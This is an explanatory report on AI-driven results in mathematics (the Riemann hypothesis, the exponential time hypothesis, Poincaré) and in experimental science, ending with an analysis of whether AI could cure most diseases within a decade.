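Twenty days later OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The goal is to find a setting of the switches that meets every condition. With 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings. The hypothesis states that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, and hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems are hard too.

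OpenAI's method takes fewer steps than that for large n, and it counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding one. It does not settle P versus NP, the Millennium problem of whether computers can solve such puzzles in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than any exponential but still outgrows every fixed power. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found the disproof on 16 October and that the Lean check finished the next day. Anthropic dates the core of its own disproof to the same day and credits it to a Claude model working without human input. Neither method makes practical software faster.

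OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations behind the strong nuclear force are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI at first gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. The committee accepted it in November but complained that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it depends on.

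### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is in effect a claim about the size of this error. If it is true, the error at one million cannot exceed about 550, and for larger numbers x it never grows much faster than the square root of x.

The guarantee comes from the zeta function, which takes numbers of the form a + bi, where a is the real part. Riemann found an exact formula for the count of primes up to x, with a correction for each point where the zeta function equals zero. A zero with real part a adds a correction that grows roughly like x^a. Apart from some zeros that hardly matter, the zeros come in pairs mirrored around a = 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is that these all have real part exactly 1/2, which would make the errors as small as possible.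 In October OpenAI's model had already proved that all the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. In Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich said that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", mathematics' most famous prize.

On 20 November, after working with Claude for about six weeks, Alpöge published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, spread over 175,187 files. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument. They also confirmed that Alpöge's statement matches the library's existing definition of the hypothesis, so he had not proved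 something easier by mistake. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

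### Matrices and spheres

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices takes up much of the world's computing power. The schoolbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, or a billion if n is 1,000. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and one of the October manuscripts lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.37 reduces the billion to about 13 million, and 2.25 reduces it to 5.6 million. But the constant factors are so large that nobody has found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is also the lower limit, with the exponent checked in Lean. Many researchers had expected the limit to be 2.

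The year's last big result concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if they can deform one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also forbids creases, so that calculus works throughout. The conjecture was that any space that is the same as a four-dimensional sphere by the looser standard is also the same by the stricter one. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) recounts that John Milnor showed in 1956 that the corresponding claim fails in seven dimensions.

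On 4 December OpenAI released six papers in which a model constructs four-dimensional spaces that are topologically but not smoothly the same as the ordinary sphere. The main paper distinguishes them from the sphere using a calculation that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. The calculation would give matching answers if the spaces were smoothly the same, but it gives different ones. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford University told Nature that the proof has new ideas and partly builds on his work, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026). The Lean proof establishes by another route that the conjecture is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* explains that the Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many of these spheres.

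### How many famous problems have fallen?

A company that chooses which results to announce can make a few successes look like a trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to avoid this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and checking which had been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in a single year was four.

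The ranking favors problems that many other papers depend on, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and these may not be the deepest. It also counts successes on famous problems, which the companies had strong reasons to try first. In the October release, the model solved about 9 percent of the problems posed, which is a better guide to how often a model succeeds, although OpenAI chose those problems too.

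djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The year's headlines encourage it, since the results on unit distances, fluids, switches and spheres all refuted something. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

### Why mathematics came first

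Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the model has an automatic checker, it can discard the failed proofs itself, and nobody has to read 300 plausible arguments to find the three or so that work. The low success rate then matters only because the extra attempts use computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* applies this principle to a set of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check any answer a model proposes.

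Lean cannot fully explain the progress in mathematics, because people checked the unit distance proof and two-thirds of the problems solved in October came without checker code. Mathematics also helps because mathematicians have usually stated the question exactly, and everything needed to judge a proof is on the page, so a model can look for its own mistakes without waiting for an experiment.

Attacks on cryptography are also easy to test. In July Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and proposed as an American standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps of work would withstand only 2⁶⁴. The search cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

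### Old tools or new ideas?

A skeptic could say that models solve these problems by applying known techniques more persistently than a human could. The unit distance result largely fits this description, because number theorists already knew the tools. Bloom asked whether mathematicians had learned anything new about the problem from it, and his answer was "a moderated yes". The result showed that number theory is much more useful in geometry than anyone had suspected. He expects AI to solve other old problems by finding unexpected connections and "pushing the existing technical machinery to its limit".

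Navier–Stokes is an even better example. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argues that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems are within reach and which approach to try. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done that part, so OpenAI could set thousands of agents to work on an approach that people had identified. The commenter adds that there is no such approach for P versus NP.

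The Riemann proof is harder to explain this way. In Alpöge's account, quoted in thezvi, he planned to combine two very different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right comparison. The proof builds on an older one by Sergei Stepanov, who solved a related problem by making a function equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Drawing on ideas from the simpler setting, Alpöge and Claude tried a chain of operations called theta lifts as a substitute. Claude proposed setting the chain's length to the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, which Alpöge says is one of tens of examples that left him in awe. He writes that by the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

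Lean can't verify who had which idea, and Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude. If his account is accurate, he chose the direction, and he and Claude adapted an old argument to a new setting, with important ideas from Claude. Mathematicians often get credit for originality when they adapt old arguments this way. Patience is also a poor explanation for the October results, which took about three hours of computing each on average. A skeptic can still say that none of these proofs is known to have started a new branch of mathematics, and that people chose most of the questions.

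### What a proof can confirm in physics

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world. Physicists had accepted Yang–Mills theory long before October because its predictions match measurements, and the proof that the theory exists did not make those predictions more accurate. The proof would still have been valid if the measurements had disagreed with the theory.

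Anthropic's models also completed a difficult calculation in particle physics. Physicists calculate how particles behave by adding up corrections, which they represent with diagrams and classify by the number of loops in each diagram. This calculation went to nine loops. A writer on Planet Musings, a collection of science blogs, calls it a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts, but also "in a sense" a mathematics problem that yields no fundamental new insight into physics.

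An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to get a realistic theory of quantum gravity, which would be new physics, and failed, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. A model may well eventually write down a theory with no contradictions. Physicists would then need to find an observation for which that theory and its rivals predict different results, and an instrument sensitive enough to make it. Producing the theory in 88 hours instead of 20 years would not speed up either step.

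### Proofs that nobody understands

After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They objected that AI companies use open problems to test their models and may close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Peter Woit of Columbia University makes a similar complaint in *Slopocalypse*. He argues that mathematicians earn credit by solving famous problems, but that the solutions matter mainly as a sign of new understanding. In his view, OpenAI took the credit in bulk without supplying much of the understanding.

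The proofs support part of this complaint. Buckmaster called the first language-model proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems in the October release. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof.

People can still come to understand a proof later, though, sometimes quickly. A week after the unit distance result, people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). The Riemann proof soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, and specialists have begun to follow it. A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) thinks that working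 to understand proofs in this way will become a larger part of the job, and that the profession will have to value it more.

Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the exponential time hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, is less hopeful. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says he would have preferred a human to disprove the hypothesis, because a person can also explain the thinking behind a solution, which often matters more than the solution. He expects AI to do most of the solving while people verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

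## How far have they got in laboratory science and technological invention?

Claims about cells and crystals have to be tested by experiment, and AI has so far made fewer undisputed discoveries in the experimental sciences than in mathematics. Anthropic observes in *Claude accelerates protein design* (2026) that most recent AI discoveries came in fields where results can be checked fairly quickly.

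### Checking by experiment

Each experiment takes time and money, so a laboratory can test only a few of the candidates a model proposes. The results are also noisy. If a model suggests 1,000 drugs, of which ten work, a test might correctly pass nine of the ten but wrongly pass 5 percent of the rest. About 50 useless drugs would then pass along with the nine that work. Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, would not pass invalid proofs in this way. The laboratory has to test all 59 drugs again, preferably by another method, because the same test may repeat its mistakes.

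The test may also measure the wrong thing. A drug can make eye cells in a dish behave better without improving anyone's sight, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Discovery Models* that language models tend to propose candidates that look plausible, but that plausibility is a poor guide to how well a molecule works. They add a statistical model to the language model. It learns from each result, predicts how well untested candidates will do and estimates how far off each prediction may be. Their system then tests the candidates that look either good or informative. After 200 evaluations on an antibody-design task, its antibodies had a binding energy 18.2 percent lower (lower is better) than those of a language model that only reflected on its own results.

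### Models trained on measurements

In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du calls language models "scientists" because they read, reason and suggest experiments. She calls models trained on data from one field "simulators" because they predict what a physical system will do. AlphaFold, the most successful AI system in biology, is a simulator.

Few problems in biology come with as much good data and as clear a test as predicting how a protein folds. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together probably touch in the folded protein. DeepMind could test the system fairly in a regular contest, where the organizers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories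 had worked out but not yet published.

AlphaFold predicts in minutes protein structures that could take a laboratory months or years to determine, and its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It works best alongside experiments. Jedlička gives the example of Pfs48/45, a protein that the malaria parasite needs in order to develop inside a mosquito. Researchers could not determine its structure with the leading experimental methods until they combined their measurements with an AlphaFold prediction. They can now see which parts of the protein might be useful in a vaccine.

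Other simulators also depend on earlier human work. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, but Du notes that its training data came from fifty years of physics-based weather modeling. Scale has helped less where theory and measurements are thin. DNA sequences are plentiful, but 98 percent of the human genome doesn't code for proteins, and nobody knows what most of that portion does. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, cites tests in which large models trained on DNA were not substantially better at predicting how genes are regulated than machine-learning methods from the previous decade. The loss of the DNA models does fall as they grow, so here too loss is a poor guide to a particular ability.

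### Reading papers and analyzing data

Robin is a system of language-model agents from FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco. Its developers entered the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that the system reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease with a laboratory test for each, and ranked them. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear waste. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 existing drugs that might do this. It read all 551 papers in about 30 minutes, which would take a person an estimated 294 hours.

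People tested five of Robin's top suggestions and uploaded the data. Its analysis agent found that a compound called Y-27632 made the cells clear more waste, and Robin recommended measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. In a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, which works the same way as Y-27632 and is already used in Japan to treat glaucoma. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026 adds a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. It also reports tests in cells taken more directly from human eyes, according to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*.

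Robin's developers call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which is too strong. People chose the disease, replaced the material Robin wanted the cells to swallow with beads that were easier to get, and wrote detailed instructions for the data analysis. Robin also used its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the developers turned the procedure into a fixed program. Robin proposed the hypothesis and the drugs, but a single paper had already reported the key link, that Y-27632 helps such cells clear waste. The developers told The Scientist that this was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move that DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against a Go champion in 2016.

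The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of waste 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The difference would matter to a drug company deciding whether to spend money on ripasudil.

Biomni, from Stanford University, leaves more of the choices to scientists and does more of their routine work. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and it picks suitable databases and software, makes a plan and writes the code. The scientist can step in at any stage. In one example, Biomni analyzed 458 files from wearable sensors in under an hour, a job its developers thought would take a person about 60 hours. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that experts rated Biomni's written procedures for copying pieces of DNA at about 4.5 out of 5, level with those of human experts. A laboratory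 then carried out one of Biomni's procedures successfully.

Much of Biomni's ability comes from its tools. Biomni correctly diagnosed patients from their full genomes about 85 percent of the time, against 5 percent for the language model Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Laura Luebbert's team found something similar when they asked several agents, including Biomni, to fetch virus sequences from a public database. None was consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset until the team added an ordinary program that retrieves the data by fixed rules, which raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent.

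More than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype of Biomni by July 2026, according to Stanford University (2026). Of all laboratory skills, language models are now probably best at analysis. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files on two chemical samples, and the model matched the laboratory's results within 23 minutes, including a purity of 96.4 percent against the laboratory's 96.33. This task is easier than working out the structure of an unknown molecule, which GPT-5 did badly in the Scientific Discovery Evaluation.

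### A language model with a robot laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to design experiments that robots carried out. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. The process uses the contents of broken-open bacteria, mixed with DNA for the desired protein and many salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from the brightness. In each round, GPT-5 designed recipes, the robots mixed and incubated them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

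OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes six rounds of experiments with more than 36,000 recipes. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per liter. The scientific paper, Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 29,527 recipes in the six rounds and 36,000 in the whole project, which took six months.

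Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that controlled the robots and worked to make the measurements less noisy. At first, the yields of identical mixtures on the same plate could vary by more than 40 percent. The staff reduced the typical variation to 17 percent by changing some of the stock solutions. With 40 percent variation, it takes roughly 32 copies of each recipe to be fairly sure that one yields 20 percent more than another, compared with about six copies at 17 percent.

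It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when it gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper that reported the $698 record. But the staff had also just switched to a better DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. However, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that proved important in the record-setting paper before it was given that paper. The $698 figure comes from another group's laboratory, so differences between the laboratories may explain some of the gap. A conventional search program might also have done well with nearly 30,000 trials.

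Only two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs were seriously flawed, one because a unit-conversion error left every well with nothing but two sugars. But the new recipes may not work well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on 12 others, they could detect nine, and only six appeared in a standard laboratory test.

The project shows that a language model can direct thousands of real experiments toward a goal that people set and a machine can measure. It is much weaker evidence that a model could choose what to measure.

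### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Anthropic gave Claude a more open-ended task, to find interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that about 950 agents had searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out 3,500, then narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

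Scientists already knew of the enzyme, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, so Anthropic claimed only to have recognized the repeats and their possible role. Anthropic had not established what the system does or whether it can edit genes. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary.

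Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic told reporters that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

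No public evidence contradicts Anthropic, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data. If the company is right, two groups found the same pattern independently, which makes the pattern more likely to matter, and Claude would deserve credit for quickly finding what experts had found before. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the search was not much of a test of Claude's ability to discover anything. Either way, somebody still has to run experiments to learn what the enzymes do.

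### New materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that it had used a neural network, GNoME, to find 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no combination of other known compounds of the same elements has lower energy. GNoME estimated the energy of each candidate. DeepMind then checked the promising ones with a slower quantum-mechanical calculation and trained GNoME further on the results.

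GNoME predicted these crystals. Du repeats the claim that it "discovered" them, a feat supposedly equivalent to 800 years of experimental work, but a chemist cannot tell from a low calculated energy how to make a crystal or whether it would be useful. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary use.

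Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to try to make predicted materials. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. In 2023 the team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and it described the 41 as novel. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reanalyzed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. The chemists thought that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds of this kind. The Berkeley team replied that it had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and it accepted that a person could analyze the X-ray data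 more carefully.

The robots could make compounds quickly, but their software was poor at identifying them. More recent work has often pursued goals that are easier to measure than novelty. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist run by a language model, used data from 100 automated experiments to choose the best mix of five metals for a catalyst, Jedlička reports. Simulators have also become more general. MACE-MP predicts how atoms interact in solids, liquids and gases, whereas older models usually covered a narrow class of materials. Startups such as Periodic Labs are combining AI models with automated synthesis. Their case will be stronger once other laboratories can make their materials and find them better than existing ones.

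### Why invention may lag behind discovery

A discovery becomes an invention when somebody turns it into something that works and is worth using. The new methods for multiplying matrices are still only discoveries, because nobody has found a case in which they save time in practice.

Bottlenecks are one reason why invention may lag. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who studied them in the 1960s, gives the size of their effect. If p is the share of the time that one part takes, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

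S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, four for thinking and six for experiments, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. Then p is 0.4, s is 100, and the overall speedup S is 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7. The project still takes just over six months.

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones describe production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. In a model of this kind, the weakest links hold back growth, however productive the other tasks become. A simple version with two tasks is

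output = (0.4 × a^r + 0.6 × b^r)^(1/r)

where a is productivity in thinking, b is productivity in experiments, and r measures how easily one can replace the other. Both a and b start at 1, and AI raises a to 100. If thinking can replace experiments perfectly (r = 1), output rises about 41-fold. As r approaches 0, the gain falls to 6.3-fold. If r is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and the gain is 1.7-fold.

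Optimists and pessimists about AI in science therefore disagree largely about r, which varies from one problem to another. AlphaFold's predictions can often replace a measured structure, but nobody can yet work out what Anthropic's enzymes do by reasoning alone. The weak-link model does not rule out explosive growth. Aghion and his coauthors show that, under some conditions, growth could accelerate without limit if machines took over every task in producing ideas.

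Progress may also need more and more research. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three coauthors, treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years. At that rate, a single 1.7-fold gain from AI would offset nine or ten years of decline, so AI would have to keep improving research to raise growth for long. The paper may overstate the decline, because it counts each doubling as the same amount of progress even though each adds twice as many transistors as the one before.

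The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also consider the time people need to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes improving AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations adopt those products and reorganize around them. They give the example of factory owners who gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor.

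The 10,000 laboratories using Biomni are evidence that scientists can adopt software much faster than factories adopted electric motors. But a laboratory can install Biomni in an afternoon and go on choosing, funding and running its experiments as before. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for changes that need new buildings, training or rules than for programs a researcher can try alone.

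### Making the slow part faster

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but AI may shorten that too. The table starts with the same ten-month project.

| Thinking | Experiments | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | no faster | 1.7 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 2 times faster | 3.3 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10 times faster | 15.6 times faster |
| no faster | 10 times faster | 2.2 times faster |

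Making experiments ten times faster does more on its own than making thinking 100 times faster, and doing both does far more than either.

Models can speed up laboratory research by reducing the number of experiments needed. Anthropic reports that 40 percent of the proteins its Mythos Preview model designed to attach to a protein called RBX1 did so in laboratory tests. In an earlier competition, the rate for human entrants was 3.7 percent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. On average, a laboratory would have to test 27 of the entrants' designs to find one that works, but only two or three of the model's. Testing fewer designs saves money, but it saves little time if the laboratory can test all 27 on one plate. It saves more time if each design needs a separate experiment. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the developers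 of Robin and of Co-Scientist, a similar system from Google, also want better access to negative and unpublished results, which could let a model skip experiments that have already failed elsewhere.

Robots can also shorten the wait between experiments. Smith and colleagues completed the last three rounds of their project in two months, although a typical mixture needed 20 hours to incubate. They expect automated experiments to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years. But they also found that chemicals and supplies, rather than staff, account for most of an automated laboratory's costs. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments may therefore run out of money while it still has ideas to test, unless the experiments also become cheaper. The protein project reduces this problem slightly, because cheaper protein makes other experiments cheaper.

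*Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that King's robot Adam had identified 12 yeast genes responsible for particular chemical reactions. Robots alone were not enough, because Adam also needed a detailed logical model of yeast before it could form a hypothesis. GPT-5 began the protein project with only what it had learned in training, so such a system may be easier to move to a new problem, though Ginkgo's staff still had to program the robots.

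Simulation could save the most time, because a reliable prediction can replace an experiment. But simulators must be trained on measurements, which in much of biology are scarce, expensive or of doubtful relevance to people. Some experiments also have a minimum length. To learn whether a drug makes mice live longer, researchers have to wait for the mice to die, which can take more than two years, unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan. Researchers would still have to wait that long at least once to confirm that the sign is reliable.

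## Can AI cure most diseases within a decade?

More than 90 percent of the drugs that companies test in people never reach the market, and the average new drug takes about 12 years to develop. AI executives who predict an end to most disease by the mid-2030s expect AI to greatly improve both figures. Drug-company executives, who already use AI, expect smaller improvements.

### What Amodei and Hassabis have promised

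Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the most detailed promises. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumed that "powerful AI" had arrived and listed what the next 5 to 10 years might then bring:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95 percent or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and of most genetic disease
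- cures for most mental illness
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

He expected some details to be wrong. He thought all this could happen 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came early.

Amodei's later statements vary in confidence. At Davos in January 2025 he said that 100 years of biological progress in five or ten was possible "if we really get this A.I. stuff right", according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). In July 2026 he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year, and blamed the models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He then predicted on X that cures for most diseases could arrive within about five to ten years,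 "as crazy as it may sound", in a post that Mint dates to September.

In the investor video of 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express. That sets a deadline of November 2036, at the late end of the range he gave in 2024. He was promoting a share sale, but he also has a personal reason to care. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that his father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs arrived that cure about 95 percent of patients.

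Demis Hassabis has been vaguer. He stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026 but still heads the drug company Isomorphic Labs, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. In an undated clip played by the Center for Humane Technology, he says that "one day maybe" AI will help to cure all disease. Elsewhere he has suggested that this could happen within a decade, and that AI could shrink ten years of drug discovery to weeks. Discovery is only the first part of developing a drug, so AI could speed it up that much without helping to cure all disease within a decade.

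Politicians have made milder versions of the promise, such as managing cancer rather than curing it. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said new supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five or eight years. Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer program, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could certainly make a "massive dent" in cancer in that time, but that AI alone would not solve it.

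### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist," an AI that chooses experiments, carries them out through robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things. He thinks skeptics instead picture a program that only analyzes existing data and is therefore useless if the data are bad.

He then argues that progress in biology depends on rare discoveries, usually of tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He estimates that about one major discovery is made each year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. If AI produced such tools ten times as often, he thinks most medical advances would follow.

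He argues from history that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many also don't depend on one another, so copies of a model could pursue them at the same time.

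Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because he accepts limits such as the speed of living cells and the lack of good data. Some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a minimum time, so he is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year. But he thinks AI might find ways to use cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals, or design instruments that collect the missing data.

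CRISPR is his best example, since a system that had read everything might well have noticed what people missed. But it also shows how long a treatment can take to follow a discovery. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and the first treatment based on it won approval in late 2023. With the same delay, a tool that AI invents in 2028 would lead to its first approved treatment in 2039.

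Amodei's forecast for cancer also requires more than a tenfold speed-up. He bases it on death rates that have fallen by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the death rate would be 64 percent lower after 50 years and 87 percent lower after 100, and a 95 percent fall would take 148 years. So even if AI fit a century of progress into a decade, which would be a great achievement for medicine, about an eighth of today's cancer death rate would remain.

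### From a target to an approved drug

Researchers usually begin by choosing a drug target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that they want a drug to act on. They find or design a compound that binds to the target, then adjust it so that it reaches the right tissue without poisoning the patient. Next they test it in cells and animals. In the United States, the company developing the drug then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people.

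Phase I trials give the drug to a small number of people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase II trials test whether it seems to work in patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. If the results are good, the company applies to the FDA for approval.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade group, and its partners measured how often drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updates the figures with 10,954 development programs. A drug tested against two diseases counts as two programs.

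| Stage | Passed, 2011–2020 | Passed, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| FDA review | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| All four | 7.9% | 6.7% |

The last row is the product of the others. For the earlier period, 0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079. Of every 100 drugs that entered trials, 52 passed Phase I, 15 passed Phase II, about nine passed Phase III and eight won approval.

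The same multiplication shows how much improving a single stage would help. Early data on AI-discovered drugs suggest that about 85 percent pass Phase I and 40 percent pass Phase II, so the table uses those rates and two extreme cases.

| Change | Approved, at 2011–2020 rates | Approved, at 2014–2023 rates |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 85% pass Phase I | 12.9% | 12.0% |
| 40% pass Phase II | 10.9% | 9.6% |
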